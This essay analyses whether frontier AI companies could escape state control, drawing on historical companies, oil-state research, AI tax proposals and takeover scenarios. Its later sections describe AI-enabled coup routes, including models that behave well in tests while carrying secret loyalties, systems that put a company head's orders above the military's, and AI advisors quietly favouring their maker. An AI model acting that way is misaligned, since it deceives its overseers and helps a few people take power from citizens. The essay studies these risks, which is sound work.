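# Could an AI company's economic dominance become political power beyond the reach of states?

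## What would it mean for a company to be beyond the reach of states, and has one ever been?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a company with the most advanced systems could become so rich and capable that no government could tax, regulate or stop it. Others expect antitrust law, taxation and the state's command of armed force to keep such a company under control, as they have with very large companies before. The debate is about frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is mostly about the future, though the growth of these companies in 2026 has made it less abstract.

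People ask this about AI companies more than about banks or oil companies because AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Until now, very large projects have needed many people, who can strike, leak or quit. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. The owner of enough AGI could do without most of these workers. The same profile estimates that about half of world output goes to pay for human labor, and a company that could replace much of that labor would be competing for a share of that money.

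### Terms

Economic dominance means control of so large a share of income, or of a product so hard to replace, that customers and governments have no alternative. This differs from political power. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025), a study of AI companies and states, starts from that definition but widens it to include any ability to influence, constrain or enable the other side. Weber's narrower definition is the better test here, because a company that gets what it wants from a friendly government has not shown that it could win against a hostile one.

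A company is beyond the reach of states, then, when no government will, can afford to, or is able to make it obey the law. That gives three routes out:

- **Capture.** A government could restrain the company but chooses not to, because the company has won over those who decide. 80,000 Hours imagines AI-run lobbying that offers each member of Congress money and expert help with re-election.
- **Dependence.** A government could restrain the company, but losing its taxes or services would cost too much. In a scenario that 80,000 Hours sets in 2032, AI companies pay most federal tax, and a president's proposal to block a merger dies after forecasts of economic collapse.
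- **Overpowering.** A government tries to restrain the company and fails, because the company is stronger. A company far ahead in hacking might, for instance, disable the army's own AI systems.

Real cases will mix these. In the merger scenario, the alarming forecasts come from economic models that run on the company's own AI, so the dependence also involves some capture. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine claim that powerful actors who get their income from AI will lose their reasons to invest in people. This "intelligence curse" is mainly an argument about dependence.

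### What a state can do to a company

A state can tax a company's profits, fine it, or forbid it to operate without a license. It can break the company up under antitrust law and cancel its government contracts. In extreme cases, it can seize the company's property and arrest its leaders.

AI companies are exposed to state power in some further ways because their product depends on chips in data centers, which are much harder to move than a legal headquarters. Singh and Reuel list restrictions on semiconductors, compulsory use of government-controlled data centers, and disconnection from state-backed electricity grids. Disconnection would do serious harm because data centers need so much power. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centers worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, more than double the recent level.

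The same authors say a company can respond by refusing orders, lobbying, keeping its models closed to inspection, or threatening to leave. In Singapore, for example, where the technology industry contributed 17.7% of GDP in 2024, they think a threat to relocate might be enough to deter strict oversight. Most states therefore have much the same legal powers, but what they stand to lose by using them varies a great deal.

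### How large the companies are

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and its shares closed just above $97 on their first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI is still private, but unnamed sources told Bloomberg that new funding valued it at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, first passed $4 trillion in market value in January 2026.

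Revenue is much smaller. Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to press coverage of its filing collected in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Alphabet took in $127.58 billion in the same quarter (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). The US federal government collected a record $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, according to the Treasury (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund projected world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates (*World Economic Outlook*, April 2026).

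The table multiplies the latest quarter by four for Anthropic and Alphabet, so it shows a sales pace and not a completed year.

| | Yearly revenue at latest pace | Valuation | Compared with US federal receipts | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $50 billion | $1.25 trillion (reported) | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Anthropic | about $68 billion | $1.5 trillion (at share sale) | 1.3% | 0.05% |
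| Alphabet | about $510 billion | over $4 trillion (January 2026) | 9% | 0.4% |
| US federal government | $5.4 trillion | n/a | 100% | 4.3% |

80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Walmart, the largest by revenue in its comparison, took in $680 billion, or about 0.6%. That figure overstates Walmart's share of the world economy, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, while GDP does not count the same goods twice.

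Comparisons of market value with GDP are even more misleading. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, observes that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, has a market value just below Germany's annual GDP. GDP is the value of what Germany produces in one year, while market value is what investors would pay today for all the profits they expect Nvidia ever to make. Nvidia's managers cannot spend that amount.

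One percent of world output is about $1.26 trillion, nearly 19 times Anthropic's latest revenue pace. That gap may not last long, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year. But extrapolating that growth very far would be a mistake. OpenAI's revenue pace did not change between the end of September and the end of November, and EconoTimes put its quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's own projections.

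Both companies also need outside money. Tsai quotes a report that Anthropic has close to a trillion dollars of computing commitments, and Deutscher cites one from July that put OpenAI's chip and data center commitments above $665 billion. Companies with commitments this large depend on lenders, suppliers and stock exchanges, all of which answer to some government.

### Three companies that met a state

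The English East India Company came closer to being a state than any company has since. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade in Asia. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. In 1764 they defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, who the next year granted the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of some 200,000 men.

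The British government was never in that position. In 1772 the East India Company ran short of cash and asked for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the following year and passed the Regulating Act. The act made the company accept a governor-general and council whose first members Parliament named, and required its directors to show ministers their correspondence on revenue and military affairs. The company fought back by lobbying, and in 1783 it helped defeat a bill that would have handed its government of India to commissioners chosen by Parliament. But in 1784 Parliament set up a Board of Control with authority over the company's political affairs. Later acts took away its trading monopolies, and the Crown took over its rule in 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

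The first serious regulation came eight years after the tax grant, and the company stopped governing ninety-three years after the grant. Parliament could act because the company needed money and a renewed charter from it, and because the directors and shareholders lived in Britain. The delay harmed people in Bengal, where the famine of 1769–70 killed more than a million even on low estimates while the company went on collecting revenue.

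Standard Oil had no army and resisted governments with lawyers and political money. John D. Rockefeller founded it in Ohio in 1870, and within about a decade it controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio company to leave the wider Standard Oil trust, and Rockefeller's group eventually regrouped as a New Jersey holding company, out of Ohio's reach. Moving to another state did not protect it from the federal government. Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued in 1906 under the Sherman Antitrust Act, which Congress had passed in 1890, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the business into 34 companies.

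The Standard Oil case took four and a half years from lawsuit to final judgment, which came about thirty years after the company gained a near-monopoly. The government needed a statute, a president willing to use it, and a public that journalists such as Ida Tarbell had turned against the company. It also needed judges whom the company had not won over, and it could not take them for granted, since letters published in 1908 showed that a Standard Oil executive had been sending money to a senator from Ohio. The company obeyed the order to break up, but Rockefeller kept his proportion of the shares in the successor companies and became richer than before.

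China's government acted against Ant Group within days of its founder's public criticism of regulators. Ant ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and was preparing the largest share sale in history, worth more than $34 billion. On October 24, 2020, its founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that China's banks had a pawnshop mentality and that the country's regulators were holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on November 2, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was to begin. In January 2023, Ant announced that Ma would give up control, cutting his voting rights from more than 50% to about 6%.

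The regulators had a reasonable worry, since Ant arranged huge numbers of loans and kept only about 2% of them on its own books. American or European regulators might have shared it, but they could not have acted on it in ten days, against a company with no independent court to appeal to, no opposition party to lobby and no free press in which to complain. Ant's case is good evidence that a billion users and a vast fortune do not protect a company from a state whose leaders are determined and willing to bear the cost. The wider crackdown helped to take more than a trillion dollars off the value of Chinese technology shares. But the case is poor evidence of how quickly Washington could restrain a company that went to court.

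None of these companies was beyond the reach of its home state, though the East India Company was beyond the reach of several other states. In these cases the state won, but weaker states have fared worse. Guatemala's government expropriated idle land from the United Fruit Company in the early 1950s. A coup backed by the CIA removed the president in 1954, and the company got land back. Historians disagree about how much the company's lobbying, as opposed to fear of communism, influenced the US government, but in either case the decisive force came from another state.

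Above all, the British and American governments had time. Neither the East India Company nor Standard Oil was going to become stronger than its home government while Parliament or the courts deliberated. We can't tell from history whether that would be true of a company with AGI.

### The dispute over today's technology companies

The political scientist Ian Bremmer introduced the term "technopolar" in "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical powers, with a kind of sovereignty over digital space that governments do not fully share. In 2023 he extended the argument to AI in "The AI Power Paradox", written with Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. They argued that AI develops too fast for ordinary rulemaking, that private companies hold most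 of the expertise, and that any workable system of governance would have to include those companies as participants.

Their best evidence is that companies now make decisions that used to belong to governments. In January 2021 Facebook and Twitter shut a sitting US president out of his accounts without an order from any court or agency. Newman, writing in support of a similar view, points to Elon Musk's Starlink satellites, which provide internet access and battlefield intelligence in Ukraine. By Musk's own account, he refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so a private citizen in effect vetoed a military operation by a state at war. Newman adds that states have not become mere bystanders, and in one of her own examples, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, the government retaliated.

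Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues the opposite in *Digital Empires* (2023). She describes three rival models of regulation: an American one that relies on markets, a Chinese one that serves the state, and a European one built around individual rights. In her account, technology companies constantly fight governments, but governments have the greater power when they choose to use it. Her starkest example is China's campaign against Ant and its peers, but the European Union is a more useful example for democracies. It has few technology giants, yet American companies changed their privacy practices to comply with its data protection law, which took effect in 2018, because they did not want to lose several hundred million customers. Susana Coroado, whom Singh and Reuel cite, also doubts that technology companies will replace states, though she warns that their wealth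 may let them "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore" political power.

On the definition used here, Bradford has the stronger case about the present. Musk's refusal shows that Ukraine depended on him, but not that he could have defied an order from Washington, since he never received one. Bradford's evidence is also limited, because it comes from confrontations, and a company that has captured a government or made itself indispensable to one may never face a confrontation. This matters most in the United States, where the leading Western AI companies are based and where, by Bradford's own account, companies have had the most freedom. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law, which may reflect a sincere belief in markets or successful lobbying, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

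## Would governments that live on AI wealth still answer to citizens?

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect governments that live on AI income to stop investing in their people. If that happens, a company could gain great influence without confronting a government, because the government would need the company's money more than it needed its own people.

### How the intelligence curse is supposed to work

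Drago and Laine begin by imagining an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first, most companies would hire fewer graduates rather than fire anyone. A recession or a bad quarter would then give them an excuse to lay off junior staff. As the systems improved, the same would happen to managers and, at some companies, eventually to the chief executive. Drago and Laine admit that this last stage is speculative, and that regulation, unions and cost could slow the process.

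The money companies save on wages would go to their owners and to those who sell what AI needs, such as chips, energy and land. Money would also buy more than it does now, because anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies of a brilliant AI, whereas an investor today has to find a brilliant engineer and persuade her to take the job. People who already owned a lot would keep their lead, since outsiders could no longer overtake them by doing exceptional work.

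In this account, states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would gain no revenue from funding schools, because the graduates would earn no wages to tax. Welfare payments would be pure expense. People would also lose most of their bargaining power, because without jobs they couldn't strike. Drago and Laine don't think any of this is certain, but they expect incentives to outweigh culture and institutions in the long run.

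Their warning sign is where a government's revenue comes from. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies). Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Suppose the government of an ordinary country collects 100 units of revenue: 50 from taxes on work, 11.5 from companies and 38.5 from everything else. If automation cuts the taxes on work to 20, company taxes must rise to 41.5 to fill the gap. That is 3.6 times as much as before, and a larger share of revenue than Norway gets from oil. The example understates the gap, because people who lose their wages also buy less, which lowers sales taxes, and claim more government support.

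### What happened in oil states

Drago and Laine named their idea after the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource-rich countries tend to have worse government and poorer citizens. The usual explanation is that many of these countries are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work.

Rulers with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, worse than the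 average for sub-Saharan Africa.

Eibl and Hertog think fear explains the difference. Oman's rulers faced an organized mass movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they used oil money to buy off its supporters. In the 15 years after facing such a movement, oil states had secondary school enrollment about 15 percentage points higher than oil states that had not faced one. Separatist movements had no such effect, presumably because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own country.

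This both supports and weakens the case for the intelligence curse. It confirms that rulers with oil money often neglect people who cannot threaten them, but it also shows that a ruler who gains nothing economically from his people may still pay for their schools and hospitals. Drago and Laine reply that he could cut this spending later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would let him spot and crush a revolt before it became dangerous. Eibl and Hertog have a good answer to the first point. Welfare programs tend to last once they exist, because cutting them gives opponents a cause to organize around. But this assumes that opponents can still organize, so the point about surveillance is harder to answer.

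Norway avoided the resource curse without any threat of revolt. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. But Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials and working courts when it found oil, and few countries can establish these in advance.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, looked for the same pattern in 12 countries. They compared each with a weighted mix of countries that had resembled it beforehand but had no comparable oil shock. Democracy scores in the oil countries ended up 8% below those of their comparison groups on average, but countries that were already highly democratic, such as India and Colombia, suffered no significant harm. Drago and Laine cite this as evidence about what happens after a country discovers oil, but the main test starts from the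 year when discoveries peaked, after which a ruler might expect less oil and guard what remained. Also, neither India's government nor Colombia's gets most of its revenue from oil, so their results are weak evidence about how a democracy that drew 40% of its revenue from AI would fare.

Political scientists have also argued about whether oil causes autocracy at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that greater reliance on resources was not associated with more authoritarian rule. Some of their results even suggested that resources favored democracy. They fairly criticized earlier studies for comparing different countries over only a few decades, because researchers could easily have mistaken the effect of some older national trait for an effect of oil.

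Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only up to the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it, and about five times as often when only the larger producers were counted as oil countries. This change was hard to see in the original analysis because most of the 200 years it covered came before any country earned much from oil.

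Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, but their finding is narrower than the phrase "resource curse" suggests. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner point out that scholars use the phrase for several claims, including that oil makes countries less democratic and that it helps existing autocracies survive. The evidence from after 1980 supports the claim about autocracies surviving, but it doesn't show that a sudden fortune would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship.

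### Who owned the oil

Until the late 1960s, Andersen and Ross explain, a handful of Western companies known as the Seven Sisters kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. They did this through favorable contracts and by setting the prices at which their own subsidiaries traded with each other. Then almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized the foreign companies' assets, most of them between 1973 and 1976. Oil began to protect autocrats after they, rather than the companies, controlled the income.

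The comparison with oil states gives much more reason to fear that governments will stop answering to citizens than that companies will stop answering to governments. In a typical oil state, the government owns or controls the producer. Saudi Arabia's government and its investment fund hold nearly all of Saudi Aramco, and Norway's government owns two-thirds of Equinor. The US government has no comparable ownership or control of OpenAI or Anthropic.

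The oil companies of the decades before nationalization are a closer match for a powerful AI company. When Iran nationalized its British-run oil industry in 1951, the major oil companies boycotted Iranian oil and exports almost stopped. Two years later a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister. Yet by the late 1970s the same companies had lost control of most of their foreign fields, because oil had become scarcer and the exporting countries had learned to act together through OPEC.

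Host governments also had an advantage over oil companies that they would not have over an AI company, because oil stays in the ground when its owner leaves. A small country that seized a data center would get the chips, but the company could erase its model from them and keep running it elsewhere. The company's home government is better placed because it can reach the headquarters, the engineers and the master copies of the models.

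### From needing the money to taking orders

A government can depend on a company's taxes without being under its control. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, and the companies stay because the oil is under Norwegian waters. A company can use a government's dependence to escape the law only if it can take away something the government cannot replace and is willing to accept the losses from doing so.

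The number of companies paying matters a great deal. In the invented example, no company could put much pressure on the government by threatening to leave if ten thousand shared the 41.5 units of tax. But if one AI company paid half of that tax, its departure would remove more than a fifth of all revenue.

AI profits are also easier to move than wages. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts the tax on a worker at about a third of what the worker costs to employ. When an AI agent does the same job, the value becomes profit or capital gains, which governments tax far less, and a foreign subsidiary may own the patents and software that earn the profit. A sales tax on AI services is harder to avoid because it applies where the customers are, whether the supplier is foreign or domestic. A company that moved its headquarters would still face the tax unless it also gave up the market.

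Withdrawing the service would be a stronger threat if hospitals, banks and the tax office all ran on one company's models. But carrying out the threat would cost the company income and give the government a strong reason to seize it. The milder threat of building the next data center elsewhere is more believable, and may be enough to win a lower tax rate or a weaker rule. A government can still switch suppliers, though, as long as several companies sell similar models. It would depend fully on one company only if that company had something close to a monopoly, and perhaps only if it had also grown larger than the rest of the economy.

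### Can voters simply tax it?

The obvious objection to the intelligence curse argument is that democracies can vote to tax AI wealth and share out the money. They have rebuilt their tax systems before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state of the late nineteenth century, the modern income tax of the early twentieth and the later spread of value-added tax, each a response to a major economic shift. He adds that the response sometimes came late.

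Retired people are another difficulty for Drago and Laine's argument. Most do not work or fight, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, because they vote. Drago and Laine could reply that retirees have allies in the millions of workers who expect to retire, and that a whole population without work would have no such allies. That is possible, but such a population would also be a majority of voters.

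Drago and Laine expect competition between states to make it harder to tax AI companies to fund a basic income, because a country that did so might fall behind one that let the companies reinvest. Countries already compete on tax, and the average OECD tax rate on company profits fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in recent years. But they still tax profits, and in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum for large multinationals. In January 2026, the participating countries exempted American groups from the agreement's main provisions after pressure from the US government. The companies benefited because a powerful state took their side, so the exemption doesn't show that they are beyond the reach of states.

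The more troubling reply is that votes have force partly because governments need citizens to work and fight. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, argues that countries imposed very high taxes on the wealthy mainly around the two world wars, when governments were conscripting millions of ordinary men and had to make the rich share the sacrifice. Drago and Laine give the older example of bronze weapons, which were scarce and favored a small warrior elite until cheaper iron armed whole populations and spread power more widely. If machines did the work and the fighting, a government that ignored an election would not face a general strike or a mutiny. The vote would still count as long as officials, judges and whoever commanded the machines obeyed the law, which would depend largely on habit.

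*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) adds that citizens could lose their influence over government without anyone planning it. The economy, the state and culture have all served people partly because they needed people to run them. As AI takes over that work, each could drift away from serving people, and drift in one could speed up drift in the others. For example, AI profits could pay for persuasion that weakens the demand for regulation. On this view a company's owners might lose control too, so although the theory explains corporate rule poorly, it is a serious account of how citizens could lose power.

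In his 2023 essay series *AI and Leviathan*, the economist Samuel Hammond worries that private groups may adopt AI much faster than government offices do, and that people may come to rely on private security, courts and networks because the public versions no longer work well enough. A company could then take over a government's functions without threatening it. Hammond also worries about a state that uses AI to watch everybody, which would have little trouble controlling companies.

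### Taxing AI, or owning it

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, give the most careful account of which taxes would still work. They write α for the share of income that goes to capital and ε for how strongly people cut back their work when taxes on it rise. In their model, the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Capital now gets about a third of income. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the ceiling is 50% of output. If capital's share rose to 80%, the ceiling would drop to 18%, less than the quarter of GDP that American governments now collect in all taxes. At 95%, it would be about 5%. The economy might be much larger by then, so revenue from work could still grow in dollars while shrinking as a share of output.

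They propose a tax on consumption instead, which reaches people who live off investments as well as wages and does not discourage saving. Raising all current US tax revenue this way would take a rate of roughly 37.5%. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar view but warns that consumption taxes usually fall hardest on the poor unless the government returns the money.

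A consumption tax would raise little from a company that reinvested nearly everything in chips and data centers because its owners already had all they wanted to buy. Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing such a company's AI capital each year instead. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. Monopoly profits could in theory be taxed at close to 100%, because by definition they exceed what investors needed to make the investment. In practice, it is hard to tell monopoly profit from a fair reward for taking a risk. Brookings, which published the work as *Public finance in the age of AI*, discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that the company had no input into the analysis.

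These results counter the claim that there would be nothing left to tax. They don't settle the political question, because the model has only one country and a planner who wants everyone to be well off. It includes no lobbyists and no rival state offering a lower tax rate.

An older idea is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020. An AI company would make a binding promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to world output. A company might sign while such profits seemed remote, because it would expect to give up little. OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in a restructuring completed in October 2025, well before any excess existed. That is only one case, but it suggests that such a promise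 needs an outsider with the power to enforce it.

By 2026 American politicians were discussing whether to force AI companies to give the public part of their stock. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The shares would go into a public fund that would pay for dividends to the public and housing, among other things (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). In one survey, 69% of respondents supported making big AI companies hand over half their stock (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026).

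Drago and Laine predicted in 2025 that redistribution was unlikely to reach the top of the political agenda. It has come closer than they expected, although expressing support in a survey takes little commitment and nobody has yet had to defend such a law against the companies' full opposition. Voters in 2026 also still had jobs and paid taxes, which, according to the theory, give them their influence.

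Public ownership would change both relationships. If the shares carried votes, the government could replace a company's directors, which is more direct control than any tax. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, also see civic benefits in public ownership. But a government that owns half of a company profits when the company does. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason never to let the company fail. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the state as a shareholder for insurance against regulation. The oil evidence adds a worry about autocracies, where the political harm began when the state took over the companies' profits.

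Supporters of a public fund often point to Norway's. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts the Sanders fund at $7 trillion and objects that AI companies are nothing like the industries behind existing wealth funds. The bigger difference is that Norway's fund turns oil money into small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, so one company's troubles can't do much damage to the national budget. A fund that held half of a few American AI companies would tie the public's dividends to those companies' profits, and every proposal to restrain them would come with an estimate of what each voter would lose.

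## Could one AI company become stronger than its own government?

A government that depended on an AI company for its budget would still have police, soldiers and prisons, and the company would have to overcome them to defy it openly. 80,000 Hours makes the fullest case that this could happen in its profile of extreme power concentration, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, works at Forethought, a research organization whose staff have also published some of the best reasons to doubt it.

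### Force, money and information

Hadshar, who updated the profile in December 2025, describes three processes. In a power grab, a small group uses AI to seize an institution such as an army or a government. Economic forces could make a company rich enough to ignore institutions altogether. Interference with public understanding could leave most people unable to see what is happening or organize against it.

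Hadshar worries most about the three in combination. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. Control of a government brings more wealth and more control over information, and a confused public is slower to object. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loop that needs nobody directing it, whereas in Hadshar's version somebody may be. But even in her account, some of the interference needs no plot. People might come to rely on AI advisors that favor the company that built them, only because their training skewed them and nobody checked.

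The result might not look like a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, but the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a few people behind the scenes decide foreign policy and investment. This would be closer to capturing the government than overpowering it, and it would be harder to recognize than a battle between a company and an army.

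### Outgrowing the world

The most extreme version of the economic argument is a scenario Hadshar calls "outgrowing the world". It begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast. One developer emerges with a monopoly on the best systems and earns trillions of dollars a year. If it then grows faster than everyone else for long enough, it ends up with more than 99% of the world's resources.

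An invented example shows how long this might take. Suppose a company produces 1% of world output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The rest of the world starts out producing 99 times as much as the company, and that ratio shrinks by a factor of 2/1.03 each year. The company therefore reaches half of world output after

ln 99 / ln(2/1.03) ≈ 6.9 years

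and 99% after twice as long, or about 14 years. If the company grows by 30% a year instead, the two steps take about 20 and 40 years. At 10% they take 70 and 140, by which time patents, founders and probably governments would have come and gone.

No AI developer has yet reached the 1% starting point. Anthropic's latest annualized revenue would have to double every year for a little over four years to get there, even if all of it counted as output.

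The example also assumes that the company can get enough chips and energy. A company that used 1% of the world's electricity and doubled its use every year would need more than the world's entire present supply by the seventh year. More efficient chips would help, but making them would require new factories.

By year 14 the company would be producing more than 160 times as much as the whole world does today, and everyone else combined about one and a half times as much. Its customers could not pay for all that, so the company would have to use most of its output itself, for example as robots that build power plants and factories for more robots. Those plants and factories would take up land in some country's territory.

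Hadshar's own conditions are stricter than the example's. In a note to the profile, she says an actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and not worry that a faction inside it might later use the same strategy against the rest. The example meets the first condition only by assuming that the company keeps its monopoly and avoids seizure by any government during the seven years when everyone else is still richer. The calculation therefore does little to show whether a company could escape its government, because a company that had reached half of world output would already have escaped.

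### How a few months' lead could matter

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, describes a faster route that doesn't require a company to be rich first. Cotra points out that the top few developers have been within months of one another for the last couple of years. But the same lead in months can mean very different leads in ability. A three-month lead amounts to three months of progress if the pace is steady, but to two and a half years of progress at the old rate if AI research makes progress ten times faster.

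Cotra argues that a country will increasingly need AI to protect itself from AI-assisted hacking, fraud and attack, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If one company's system were far better than the rest, it might be the only one good enough to defend against itself. The police and armed forces would then rely on a single supplier, whose product might have been trained to put the chief executive's orders above theirs. Or the company could keep its best system to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

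Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why such an advantage might be enough. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could build systems that behave properly in tests but are secretly loyal to someone else. And a few people could have sole access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as strategy and hacking.

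The first of these favors presidents and generals, because they command the armed forces the AI would join. Secret loyalties and sole access favor the developer. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though Hadshar says these are so far very basic and easy to detect. Detection might become difficult if only the suspected company had AI good enough to do the checking. All of this also requires armies to hand over a great deal to machines they cannot check. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious, but fear that competition between countries will rush them.

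### The government's head start

The main counterargument is that the company's government could respond throughout the company's rise. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note, considers whether the first project to build AGI might become a world government, and ranks a private company as the least likely kind of project to do so. The company's home state starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to. According to the note, the government would probably intervene if a company built AGI first.

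This argument is good as long as officials recognize the danger in time and want to stop it. They may recognize it too late if an intelligence explosion is fast, or if the company's most important progress happens in models it has not released. Whether they want to stop it depends on politics. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the government does intervene, by bringing all American AI development under one council, but this gives the leading company an official role in the state. The company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisors. Within a few years, its executives could seize the council but no longer need to.

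*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter, gives the only detailed probabilities. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company make up a minority of that, about 8 percentage points, mainly because a company has to get past its own government.

Both figures assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of both would put the overall risk from company leaders acting alone at a little under 5%. The essay describes its ranges as wide and its method as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The figures are largely one informed person's guesses, useful mostly for ranking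 the routes. Controlling the future is also much harder than escaping the law. A company could be too strong for its government to arrest its leaders and still share the world with other powers, so the chance of a company escaping the law could well be higher than 8%.

Routes that include a president or other national leader account for most of the 23%. In the two likeliest, an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. Such an alliance ranks above a company acting alone because each side has what the other needs. A president who wants to ignore the courts needs people to carry out his orders, and the company could supply AI to replace staff who might resign or leak. The company needs protection from prosecutors and soldiers, most of whom the president commands. The executive branch, the part of the state best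 able to stop the company, would be helping it, though the two would still face judges, legislators and state governments.

Such a company would be out of reach of the law without being stronger than the state. It might not be very safe either, because a president who no longer needed its executives could use the same powers against them.

### The takeover that has not happened

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would find it unacceptable for a start-up to control superintelligence. He expected a close partnership, like the Pentagon's with the companies that build its aircraft, more than outright nationalization.

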